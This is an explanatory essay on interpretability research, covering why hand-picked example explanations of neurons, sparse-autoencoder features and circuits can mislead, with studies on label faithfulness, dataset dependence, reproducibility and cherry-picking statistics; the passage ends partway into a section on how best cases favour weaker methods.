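# Example explanations of neural networks: why convincing ones are hard to find and whether their quality can be reproduced

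## What an example explanation is and what it would mean to reproduce one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. An example explanation is a single case, shown to readers as evidence for a claim about a network, that consists of a part of the network, some inputs, and a statement of what the part does. Interpretability papers contain many such cases, but it is much less clear how researchers choose them, why readers find them convincing, and whether someone else would get the same result.

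The following example explanation is invented but typical. It shows the three sentences from a large collection of text on which unit 2,417 in the sixth layer of a small language model was most active. Bold type marks the word in each sentence where the unit's activity peaked.

> Every ferry to the island stayed in port because of the **storm**. (9.1)
>
> They closed the mountain road on Sunday after heavy **snow**. (8.7)
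>
> Morning flights out of Leeds left late in thick **fog**. (8.4)
>
> Label: *bad weather*

The numbers in brackets are activations. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each part of the model computes a number, and a high number means the part responded strongly there. The three sentences are the unit's top-activating examples, and the label is a short description of what the unit responds to.

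"Unit" covers several things, including neurons. A neuron is one of the network's own elements and has one activation for each token. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that, to a person, seem unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this polysemanticity. Without it, neurons would be the natural place to look for a meaning.

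Researchers therefore often look at sparse-autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the list of activations, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction, z lists the features' strengths, and λ sets how strongly training pushes most of them towards zero. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many features respond to a narrower range of text than neurons do.

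Two other kinds of explanation, circuits and saliency maps, raise the same questions of evidence. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. In the invented case, a circuit might run from unit 2,417 to a later component that makes the word "delayed" more likely. A saliency map explains one decision by colouring each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, according to how sensitive the output is to a small change there. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a typical case in which a viewer sees a picture of a cat with the ears highlighted and concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears.

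### Five claims in one figure

A reader could take any of these claims from the figure about unit 2,417:

1. The unit responds to bad weather.
2. It responds only to bad weather.
3. The network uses the unit for bad weather.
4. Most units in the network are as clear as this one.
5. The method that produced the figure works.

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Its activation must be large whenever the word is "blue", it must stay near zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand must move the model's output towards or away from blue things. The figure above gives only limited evidence for the first condition, because three examples of storms and snowfalls can't show that the unit is active whenever such weather appears. It gives no evidence for the second, because it includes no sentence on which the unit was inactive,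 or for the third, because nobody changed the activation.

A unit in a trained network can respond to a feature without the network relying on that unit to detect it. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict text and reported that the activity of one of its neurons followed sentiment. Two years later Donnelly and Roegiest switched that neuron off and found, as Leavitt and Morcos report, that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. Similar experiments have given mixed results. Morcos and colleagues found that units with a strong preference for one class of input mattered no more to a network's accuracy than units with no clear preference, whereas Dalvi and colleagues found that switching off units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than switching off less selective ones. These experiments also cannot show whether a network needed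 to learn such a unit in the first place, because they remove it from a network that was trained with the unit present.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims into the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. A claim on the lowest rung, association, might be that unit 2,417 is active when the text is about bad weather. A claim on the second, intervention, might be that turning the unit up makes the model write more about weather. A claim on the top rung, the counterfactual, concerns one particular case. It might be that the model, which wrote "delayed" after a certain sentence, would have written something else had the unit been silent. Evidence for a claim on a lower rung does not establish one on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe purely associational evidence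 in the vocabulary of the upper rungs. This mistake is easy to make because a name like "the bad-weather unit" already suggests that the unit has a function.

The claims about most units and about the method concern a population, but the figure shows only one member of it. Leavitt and Morcos say that pictures of single neurons encourage several assumptions, including that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. To judge whether unit 2,417 is representative, a reader has to know how many units the researchers looked at before choosing it. To judge the method, the reader would also want to know whether it produces equally tidy figures when there is nothing to find.

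### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reasons. The paper is about explanations of a system's decisions, but the distinction applies equally well to explanations of units. A label is faithful if it correctly describes what the unit does, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

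The three sentences about ferries, roads and flights all mention bad weather, but they are also all about a journey that went wrong. Suppose the unit responds to whatever stops people from travelling. It would then be just as active on the last word of "No trains ran on Monday because of the strike", and inactive on the last word of "We sat at the window and watched the storm". In that case "bad weather" is a plausible but unfaithful label, and the figure alone cannot show this. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The two labels here belong to the same class until somebody runs the network on the sentence about the strike.

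An accurate explanation can also look wrong. For example, the correct label for a neuron might be "causes of a failed journey, and also closing brackets after a year". Most readers would take that for a mistake, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common enough that it may well be correct. An odd explanation can mean either that the explanation method has gone wrong or that it has correctly described a network that does something odd. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, take this point from Gilpin and colleagues and add that visual inspection cannot distinguish between the two.

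Usefulness does not reliably separate good explanations from merely attractive ones. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who work with this system will do better at their task because they can use how good an explanation looks to judge when to trust the answer, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what the model relied on.

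For this and similar reasons, they conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility and should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. This argument applies to a person who only looks at the explanation. It applies less well to someone who predicts what the unit will do on the sentence about the strike and then checks, because the unit's actual response determines whether the prediction was right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper, treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and authors plainly have that incentive when they choose figures for a paper.

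Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation a few words long can only approximate a very large computation, so the two will always differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to search for a single counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and over which inputs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring this an open problem, since researchers cannot observe the model's reasoning directly and rely on different proxies, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

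### Three ways to reproduce an explanation

"Can you reproduce it?" may mean three different things when the result is a labelled unit.

A **repeat run** is the same procedure again, with the same model, text and code. For the invented figure, it should return unit 2,417 with the same three sentences and the same activations, and anything else is a failure. Many attempts fail before there is a result to compare. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a study that evaluated interpretability research by executing it, found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of its tasks, largely because of execution errors such as models that would not load. These occurred in code written by human researchers as well as code written by AI agents. The failure rate mostly reflects the condition of the code and does not show whether the explanations were right.

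The test becomes harder when the procedure involves chance. An SAE's training starts from random numbers, and retraining it from different ones produces a new set of features with a new numbering. The explanation then fails the test if no feature in the new set matches the old label. Some authors whom Nauta and colleagues cite also ask for the same explanation of two models that differ only in the random start of their training, as long as both follow the same reasoning path. This condition matters because different explanations may both be correct if the two models have learned different things.

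In a **repeat rating**, other people judge the same material without knowing the first verdict. They might score how clear the three sentences are, or write their own label. The explanation fails if the raters agree no more often than expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each score, or if their labels pick out different text. For example, if half of them write "travel problems", the original label was one reader's impression.

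In a **repeat analysis**, another researcher asks the same question, here what unit 2,417 does, but makes their own defensible choices about how to answer it. They might use a different collection of text, examine fifty sentences instead of three, include sentences with middling activations, or run an experiment in which they switch the unit off. Leavitt and Morcos call this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology. They compare inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which the inkblot can reinforce what the viewer already believes. The explanation fails this test if the second researcher reaches a conclusion that the first one's claim rules out. Differently worded explanations, such as "storm, snow and fog" and "bad weather", conflict only if they lead to different predictions about when the unit is active.

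None of the three guarantees faithfulness. The code may return the same sentences every time, every rater may say they are about weather, and a second analyst using similar news stories may agree, even though the unit responds to failed journeys. A successful repeat analysis is stronger evidence when the second analyst's choices could have exposed the error. Conversely, the accurate but ugly label about brackets would probably do badly in a repeat rating, because people who see only the three sentences have no reason to think of brackets.

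### How often examples have been the only evidence

The fullest count comes from Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve major computer-science conferences. A search for words such as "explain" and "interpret" in titles gave 606 papers. They kept 361, of which 312 introduced a new method for explaining a machine-learning model, and then recorded how the authors of those 312 had evaluated it:

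| How the authors evaluated their method | Share of the 312 papers |
|---|---|
| Anecdotal evidence only | 33% |
| Some quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| A study with human users | 22% |

The last two rows overlap because some papers did both. Anecdotal evidence here means individual examples that look reasonable and may have been hand-picked by the authors. Of the papers with a user study, 23% worked with experts in the field of application, or about one paper in twenty overall. The reviewers did not consider appendices, so a few papers in the first row may have had measurements there.

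Over the period, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews had found less evaluation. Nunes and Jannach, who covered 1990 to 2017, found some form of evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21% of 190 studies. Nauta and colleagues see the difference as a sign of progress but acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have contributed to it.

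However, some of the papers in that 58% quantified how well their explanations matched what people expected to see, rather than how faithful they were. Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including "correctness", which is faithfulness, and "coherence", which is plausibility. Seventy-three of the papers measured only one property, and it was often coherence.

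In a newer count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, the share is much lower. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a publication database and could confirm a test with human participants in 128, or 0.7%. But they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed studies described in other words or only in the body of the paper. The 22% from Nauta's team, who read the papers themselves, is a better guide to the leading conferences. Suh and colleagues' observations about the papers they did read are more useful than their count. Papers without human tests nearly always reported the algorithm's performance, at times with a few sample outputs. Many of those with human tests simply asked participants whether the explanation seemed explainable,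 which is a question about plausibility.

Neither count specifically covers figures like the one about unit 2,417. The most common explanations in the 2014–2020 papers were scores for the importance of input features, which are related to saliency maps. The papers also predate the use of SAEs on large language models. Barez and colleagues give no percentage, but they write that in current work on the inside of networks, researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.

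## How well a unit's strongest examples represent the unit

Researchers usually make a figure like the one about unit 2,417 by the same short procedure, and each step discards information about the unit. They run the network on a large collection of text, record how active the unit is on each piece, sort the pieces by activity, read the top ten or so, and write down what those have in common. For large models, another language model often does the reading and writing.

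A unit can only respond to things that the chosen collection contains, and some units show no response at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline for labelling SAE features in bulk. When Google's Gemma 2 9B model processed ten million tokens of text, 15% of the features in a large SAE never became active. With a collection closer to the training data, only 1% stayed inactive. The pipeline also shows the labelling model excerpts of 32 tokens, so Paulo and colleagues expect it to do badly on features that depend on a longer passage.

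Keeping only the ten sentences that activate the unit most strongly discards far more. Ten sentences are about 0.006% of a collection of 160,000, and these ten are not typical of it. The reader sees no text on which the unit was weakly active or inactive. The label then omits the activations and any of the ten examples that didn't fit.

### One BERT neuron on three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied this procedure to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, first with questions from the website Quora and then with different text. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer all asked about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" or "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a natural label.

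On passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top sentences opened with a date and reported events unrelated to songs, such as Everton football club discussing a new stadium in 2006, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and the band Queen signing a contract in 2010. On sentences from online novels, the top examples described people taking things out of bags and pockets, including a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. The model was the same in every run, yet any one of the three lists would have made a convincing figure.

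To find out how common this was, they took 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators read each set, and they knew which collection it came from but not whether it was a top ten or a random draw.

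| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Most of the patterns were clearly real, because the annotators found far fewer in the random sets without knowing which sets those were. The patterns in the top tens were also stronger, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets. But random directions did as well as neurons. An arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers is unlikely to stand for a concept, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten is weak evidence that the neuron stands for one.

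The last row also matters for anyone who reads examples without other annotators, because on average each annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets.

After the researchers merged patterns that meant the same thing, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have shown only one.

### Where the patterns came from

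Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the text, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

Each collection covers a narrow slice of English. When sentences are represented as points in a 768-dimensional space, the four collections form separate clouds, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its position. A neuron corresponds to one direction in this space, and the sentences farthest along it in the Quora cloud may be a long way from those farthest along it in the Wikipedia cloud. The activation ranges of a neuron's ten strongest examples from two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top example from one collection activated the neuron less than every top example from the other.

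This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but not why there are patterns at all. The paper suggests that they arise because BERT tends to place similar sentences close together. Sentences at the far edge of a cloud may come from the same neighbourhood and so resemble each other whether or not the neuron responds to the resemblance. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of distances match perfectly, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and directions without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both scores are so close to zero that it is hard to judge how much of the illusion this tendency explains.

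Some odd sentences were also in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most outlying 1%, and even 10%, of the questions.

BERT's neurons did track some things consistently. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one band to the next. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance alone would almost never produce that. The words that most often showed this pattern included "can", "is" and "are". These words stand out much less than song titles,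 and a reader of ten sentences would be unlikely to notice them.

The annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded about 0.58 patterns per direction (23 patterns in 40 directions), while another recorded 1.6 (40 in 25). They did not all read the same sets, so differences between the sets may explain some of that gap.

The study is limited to one model and mostly to one layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing. It also treats each sentence as a whole, whereas most current work records activations token by token.

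### The same problem in other networks

Labels for image networks also depend on the data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, a method that uses images in which people have marked the objects. It labels each neuron with the object whose marked regions best overlap with the neuron's strongest activations. They did this with two standard sets of images, ADE20k and Pascal, labelling the neurons separately with each.

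Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two image sets. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 384 was labelled "washer" with ADE20k and "bicycle" with Pascal. Other neurons kept nearly the same label, such as "autobus" and "bus". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one set usually scored below NetDissect's own threshold on the other, which is evidence against the neurons responding to both concepts. They suspect that the labels differ because the sets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

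Newer work on SAE features finds a similar dependence in the scores that labels receive. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had a language model label features and then tested how well another model, given only the label, could pick out the text on which the feature was active. They repeated this with different collections of text and calculated

ICC = σ²(between features) / (σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)).

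Reliability can be measured as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature got the same score every time. Changing the collection gave values of 0.15 and 0.41 for the two models tested, and values below 0.5 are usually considered poor. These results came from the most stable of the four scoring methods tried.

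Some of the instability may reflect real differences between collections. As van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge, a feature for computer code should do worse on Wikipedia. But the values were also low, at 0.18 and 0.07, when they drew new examples from the same collection, so some of the apparent disagreement between collections may be due to chance in which examples were drawn.

### Why fitting the top examples is only part of the test

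A label has to be right about when the unit is inactive as well as when it is active. Precision and recall measure how well it does:

- Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit is active.
- Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the label.

Suppose a researcher runs a network on 1,000 sentences and finds a unit that is active on 80 of them. The ten sentences that activate it most strongly all open with a date, like the Wikipedia sentences for neuron 221, so the researcher labels the unit "dates". The invented counts below compare that label with two others.

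| Label | Sentences that fit | Unit active on | Precision | Recall | Fit to top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Dates at the start of a sentence | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 10 of 10 |
| Numbers | 400 | 80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |

All three labels fit the top ten perfectly, so choosing between them requires the counts over all 1,000 sentences. "Dates" fits 60 sentences that leave the unit inactive and misses half of the sentences that activate it. "Numbers" fits every sentence that activates the unit, but also fits 320 that don't. Nine in ten sentences that fit the narrowest label activate the unit, but the label misses more than half of the sentences that do.

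Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that asking people whether a label fits the most activating inputs measures only recall. Their example is a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The label "animal" gets a perfect score because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. People could see that "animal" is too broad if they were shown a bear or a flamingo that leaves the neuron inactive, but a list of top examples can't include such a picture.

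The strongest examples test even recall only partially, because the inputs that a label misses may all rank below them. In the invented case, all 40 sentences without a date are outside the top ten.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for real labels. Earlier that year, Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Huang and colleagues drew 300 labels at random from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

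To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active there. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. A manual check found over 95% of the test sentences valid. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. GPT-4's labels scored 0.56 on F1, which combines the two measures, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The labels therefore contained real information, but they were not reliable enough to predict when a neuron would be active.

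The researchers counted any activation above zero, which is a harsh standard for recall because it includes responses too faint to matter. Bills and colleagues had also claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour at its top activations. The standard is lenient for precision, since even a faint response counted in the label's favour, yet on average about a third of the sentences that fitted a label produced no response.

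One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" at the start of another. It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. Its top examples presumably contained phrases like "on Wednesday", which fit the label but don't show whether the neuron responds to the day alone or also needs the preposition. A different neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "major" and "enormous" as on words for small things. Opposites of this kind explained at least 6 of the 100 recall failures the researchers read. In most of the others, the neuron was responding to something unrelated to its label.

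GPT-4's scores had missed these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the text for scoring. They used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", which gives the label a precision of 0.5. The scoring can reveal the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get full marks.

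They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their labels suggested. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is". If certain neurons represent the country, replacing their activations with those from a sentence about a different country should change the answer to that country's capital. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers were the exception.

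These results describe a labelling method from 2023, but a test of more recent labels also found gaps in precision. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took labels for Google's Gemma 3 27B model from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. Karne chose features whose labels named a topic and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tried other versions of the sentence. At the deepest of the four layers tested, the features were inactive on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian translations.

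People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The features missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

The gap between English and Serbian may be smaller than it looks. Karne selected features that worked in English and Russian, which puts Serbian at a disadvantage. Karne also measured activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded to an earlier word but not to that token counted as inactive. The gap between the two alphabets is harder to attribute to the method, because the selection favoured neither alphabet.

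### What happens below the top

Several studies have also examined images that activate a neuron less strongly than its top examples. Labels from *CLIP-Dissect*, a 2022 method for labelling neurons in image networks, mostly fit the top 0.1% of images, but the paper reports that images sampled from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neuron 136, which responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones, so methods based only on the highest activations label it a snow neuron.

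*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such layering is common in language models. The study ran Llama 3.2 3B on news stories in four categories and recorded each neuron's activations separately for each category. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the categories tended to occupy different ranges of activation. For neuron 1525, stories with activations near the science and technology average were about microprocessors. Stories with higher activations shifted towards business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those with lower activations shifted towards sport and world news. A reader who saw only the top examples might have labelled this neuron as responding to business.

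Haider and colleagues also tested whether the ranges mattered to the models' behavior by suppressing a neuron only when its activation fell within one category's range. This harmed the model's handling of other categories by up to 25 percentage points less than switching the neuron off entirely. That is better evidence than the sample stories, which the researchers chose to illustrate the point. But four news categories describe a neuron only coarsely, and the ranges overlapped heavily in early layers and in neurons that responded less strongly.

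### Drawing examples more widely

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, while Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using data similar to what the network saw in training. These recommendations can conflict, and which is better depends on the claim. A researcher needs ordinary data to describe what a unit mostly does in ordinary use. Claiming that the unit detects, for example, deception wherever it occurs also requires data that the network has rarely seen, because Karne's features failed most often on such data. Karne proposes drawing the top examples from several languages before anyone writes the label, but hasn't yet tested this.

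The other common remedy is to take examples from the whole range of activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* divides a neuron's range into eight equal bands and shows which categories make up each one, which is how it found the dogs in the bands below the snow. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also argues for explaining a broader range of activations, since an arbitrarily high threshold gives only a partial view of a neuron.

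Sampling examples from a wider range of activations does not always produce a better label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples were often concise and accurate about those examples but did not cover the rest. When they sampled evenly from ten bands of activation, some labels became too broad to mean much. For example, if a unit responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs, a label covering both might be "outdoor scenes", which is worse than either "snow" or "dogs". Writing a separate label for each band avoids this problem but makes the explanation longer.

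Neither remedy supplies inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive. A researcher has to look for those or write them, as with the sentence about watching a storm from a window for unit 2,417. A more thorough alternative is to judge the label against every input in the dataset. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that paying crowd workers to do this would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label.

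## How hand-picked cases differ from typical ones

Checking one label against every input in a dataset can cost hundreds of dollars, so papers usually show a few units and leave readers to assume that the others are similar. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how the authors chose those units. An example is hand-picked if they chose it for display after seeing how good it was. Hand-picking can be honest, since a clear example is often the quickest way to teach a reader what a method does. It becomes a problem when authors also use the example as evidence that the method works.

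### Few units make good examples

A good example must be readable, so that a reader can see at a glance what the unit responds to. Its label must still fit when the network runs on different text. The unit must also be typical, resembling the network's other units in the respects that matter to the claim, such as how often it is active or how much it affects the output. The rates below are invented, but they illustrate how few candidates can meet all three requirements.

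| Test | Share of remaining units that pass | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1,000 |
| Readable at a glance | 30% | 300 |
| Label holds on wider data | 30% | 90 |
| Typical of the network | 20% | 18 |

At these rates, a researcher who drew units at random would examine about 56 for each one that passed every test, but only three or four for each one that passed the readability test. The readability test also takes only about a minute, because it involves reading ten sentences, whereas the other tests need new data and measurements on many other units. Researchers are therefore strongly tempted to stop after testing readability.

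Many possible examples are ruled out because they are too hard to read, even when they come from tools built to make networks easier to read. Anthropic has published much of the work that uses these tools, and its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of SAEs and of attribution graphs, a kind of circuit diagram, as complex objects that "don't speak for themselves".

The tests also conflict with each other. In the invented network, 70% of units are not readable at a glance, so an accurate example of a typical unit would have to show one of these.

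### A convincing case is easy to find

Suppose that a method finds nothing real, but that a share p of its outputs look convincing by accident. If the cases are independent, a researcher who tries N of them will find at least one convincing case with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For example, if p is 0.14, the share of random sentence sets in which both of Bolukbasi's annotators saw a pattern, then ten tries all fail with probability (1 − 0.14)¹⁰, or about 0.22. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 78%. Many figures show three examples instead of one, and finding three takes longer, but not very long.

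| Cases tried | Chance of at least one convincing case | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 2% |
| 10 | 78% | 15% |
| 20 | 95% | 54% |
| 50 | over 99% | 98% |

The value of p for units, saliency maps or circuits could be higher or lower than 0.14. A researcher working alone may be easier to convince than two people who have to agree. Each of Bolukbasi's annotators saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. If p were one third, at least one of ten tries would succeed 98% of the time.

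Researchers can also easily lose count of N. Each additional layer, text collection or retrained SAE counts as another try if the researcher would have stopped on finding something good. Circuits offer even more opportunities because they are combinations of parts. A layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs, so someone looking for two units that seem to work together will probably find a pair with a convincing explanation.

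These numbers also determine how much a convincing case should change a reader's mind. Suppose a decent method produces convincing cases half the time. A case drawn at random from it is 3.6 times as likely to convince as one drawn from the worthless method above (0.50 / 0.14). If researchers looked at twenty cases and printed the best, the figure would almost certainly convince with the decent method and would convince 95% of the time with the worthless one. The ratio falls to 1.05, so the figure is almost no evidence about which method produced it, even though it may look identical to a case drawn at random.

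### What a random sample adds

Drawing the cases at random removes this problem, but even a perfect result in a small sample is compatible with a high failure rate. If a method's true failure rate is f, the chance that ten randomly drawn units all get convincing explanations is (1 − f)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives f = 0.26, so a method that fails 26% of the time would still produce ten successes out of ten in about one sample in twenty. This 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

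If nine of the ten explanations are convincing, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 39%. It falls to about 10% if 30 out of 30 are convincing, and to 5% if 59 out of 59 are. Ten hand-picked successes put no useful limit on the failure rate, because a method that works once in a thousand cases will produce ten successes from a large enough network.

A random sample also represents only the list it was drawn from, so if the researcher first removes every unit that was never active, or every unit whose label scored badly, the results don't cover the removed units. Even with a perfect sample, testing whether an explanation convinces people measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

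### How often tracing a circuit works

A method's yield is the share of attempted cases that gave a satisfying explanation. It is the figure readers most need to interpret a set of successes, but authors seldom publish it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the yield of a method that traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at a particular answer.

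The researchers trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the original model's neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another, or the answer. They removed the weaker nodes and arrows and grouped similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

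"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It describes the published cases as successes and as "undoubtedly a biased sample". If the same rate holds for the prompts from which those cases were chosen, there were about three failures that readers don't see for every success.

The one-quarter figure is a rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying. They also say they did not preregister hypotheses or make a blind comparison before concluding that the method had revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed.

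A low yield does not mean the successes are accidents, however. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of interventions, and an intervention would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento" by luck. Some of their intervention results are weaker evidence, because in parts of the model the procedure guarantees that features will respond as the graph predicts. Effects on the model's output don't have this problem, and they consider these the most important check.

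Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", a language model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features could make it end the line with "habit" instead. This is good evidence that the model planned its rhyme in that poem. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the replacement model lacked the right features or the original model was not planning. A reader who saw only the rabbit poem might conclude that the model always plans its rhymes.

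Searching for good cases is practical because failed attempts take fairly little time. Anthropic estimates that understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained eye can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. At two hours each, a researcher could try twenty prompts in a 40-hour week and expect about five successes, which is enough for the figures in a paper.

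Researchers also select what to show within each case. The published diagrams are subjective simplifications of much larger graphs, and those graphs are incomplete. For example, the method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so a graph can't show why the model attended to them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

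### How best cases favour the wrong methods

Hand-picking affects which methods researchers develop as well as what readers believe. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will favor changes that improve those examples, even if typical results stay bad.

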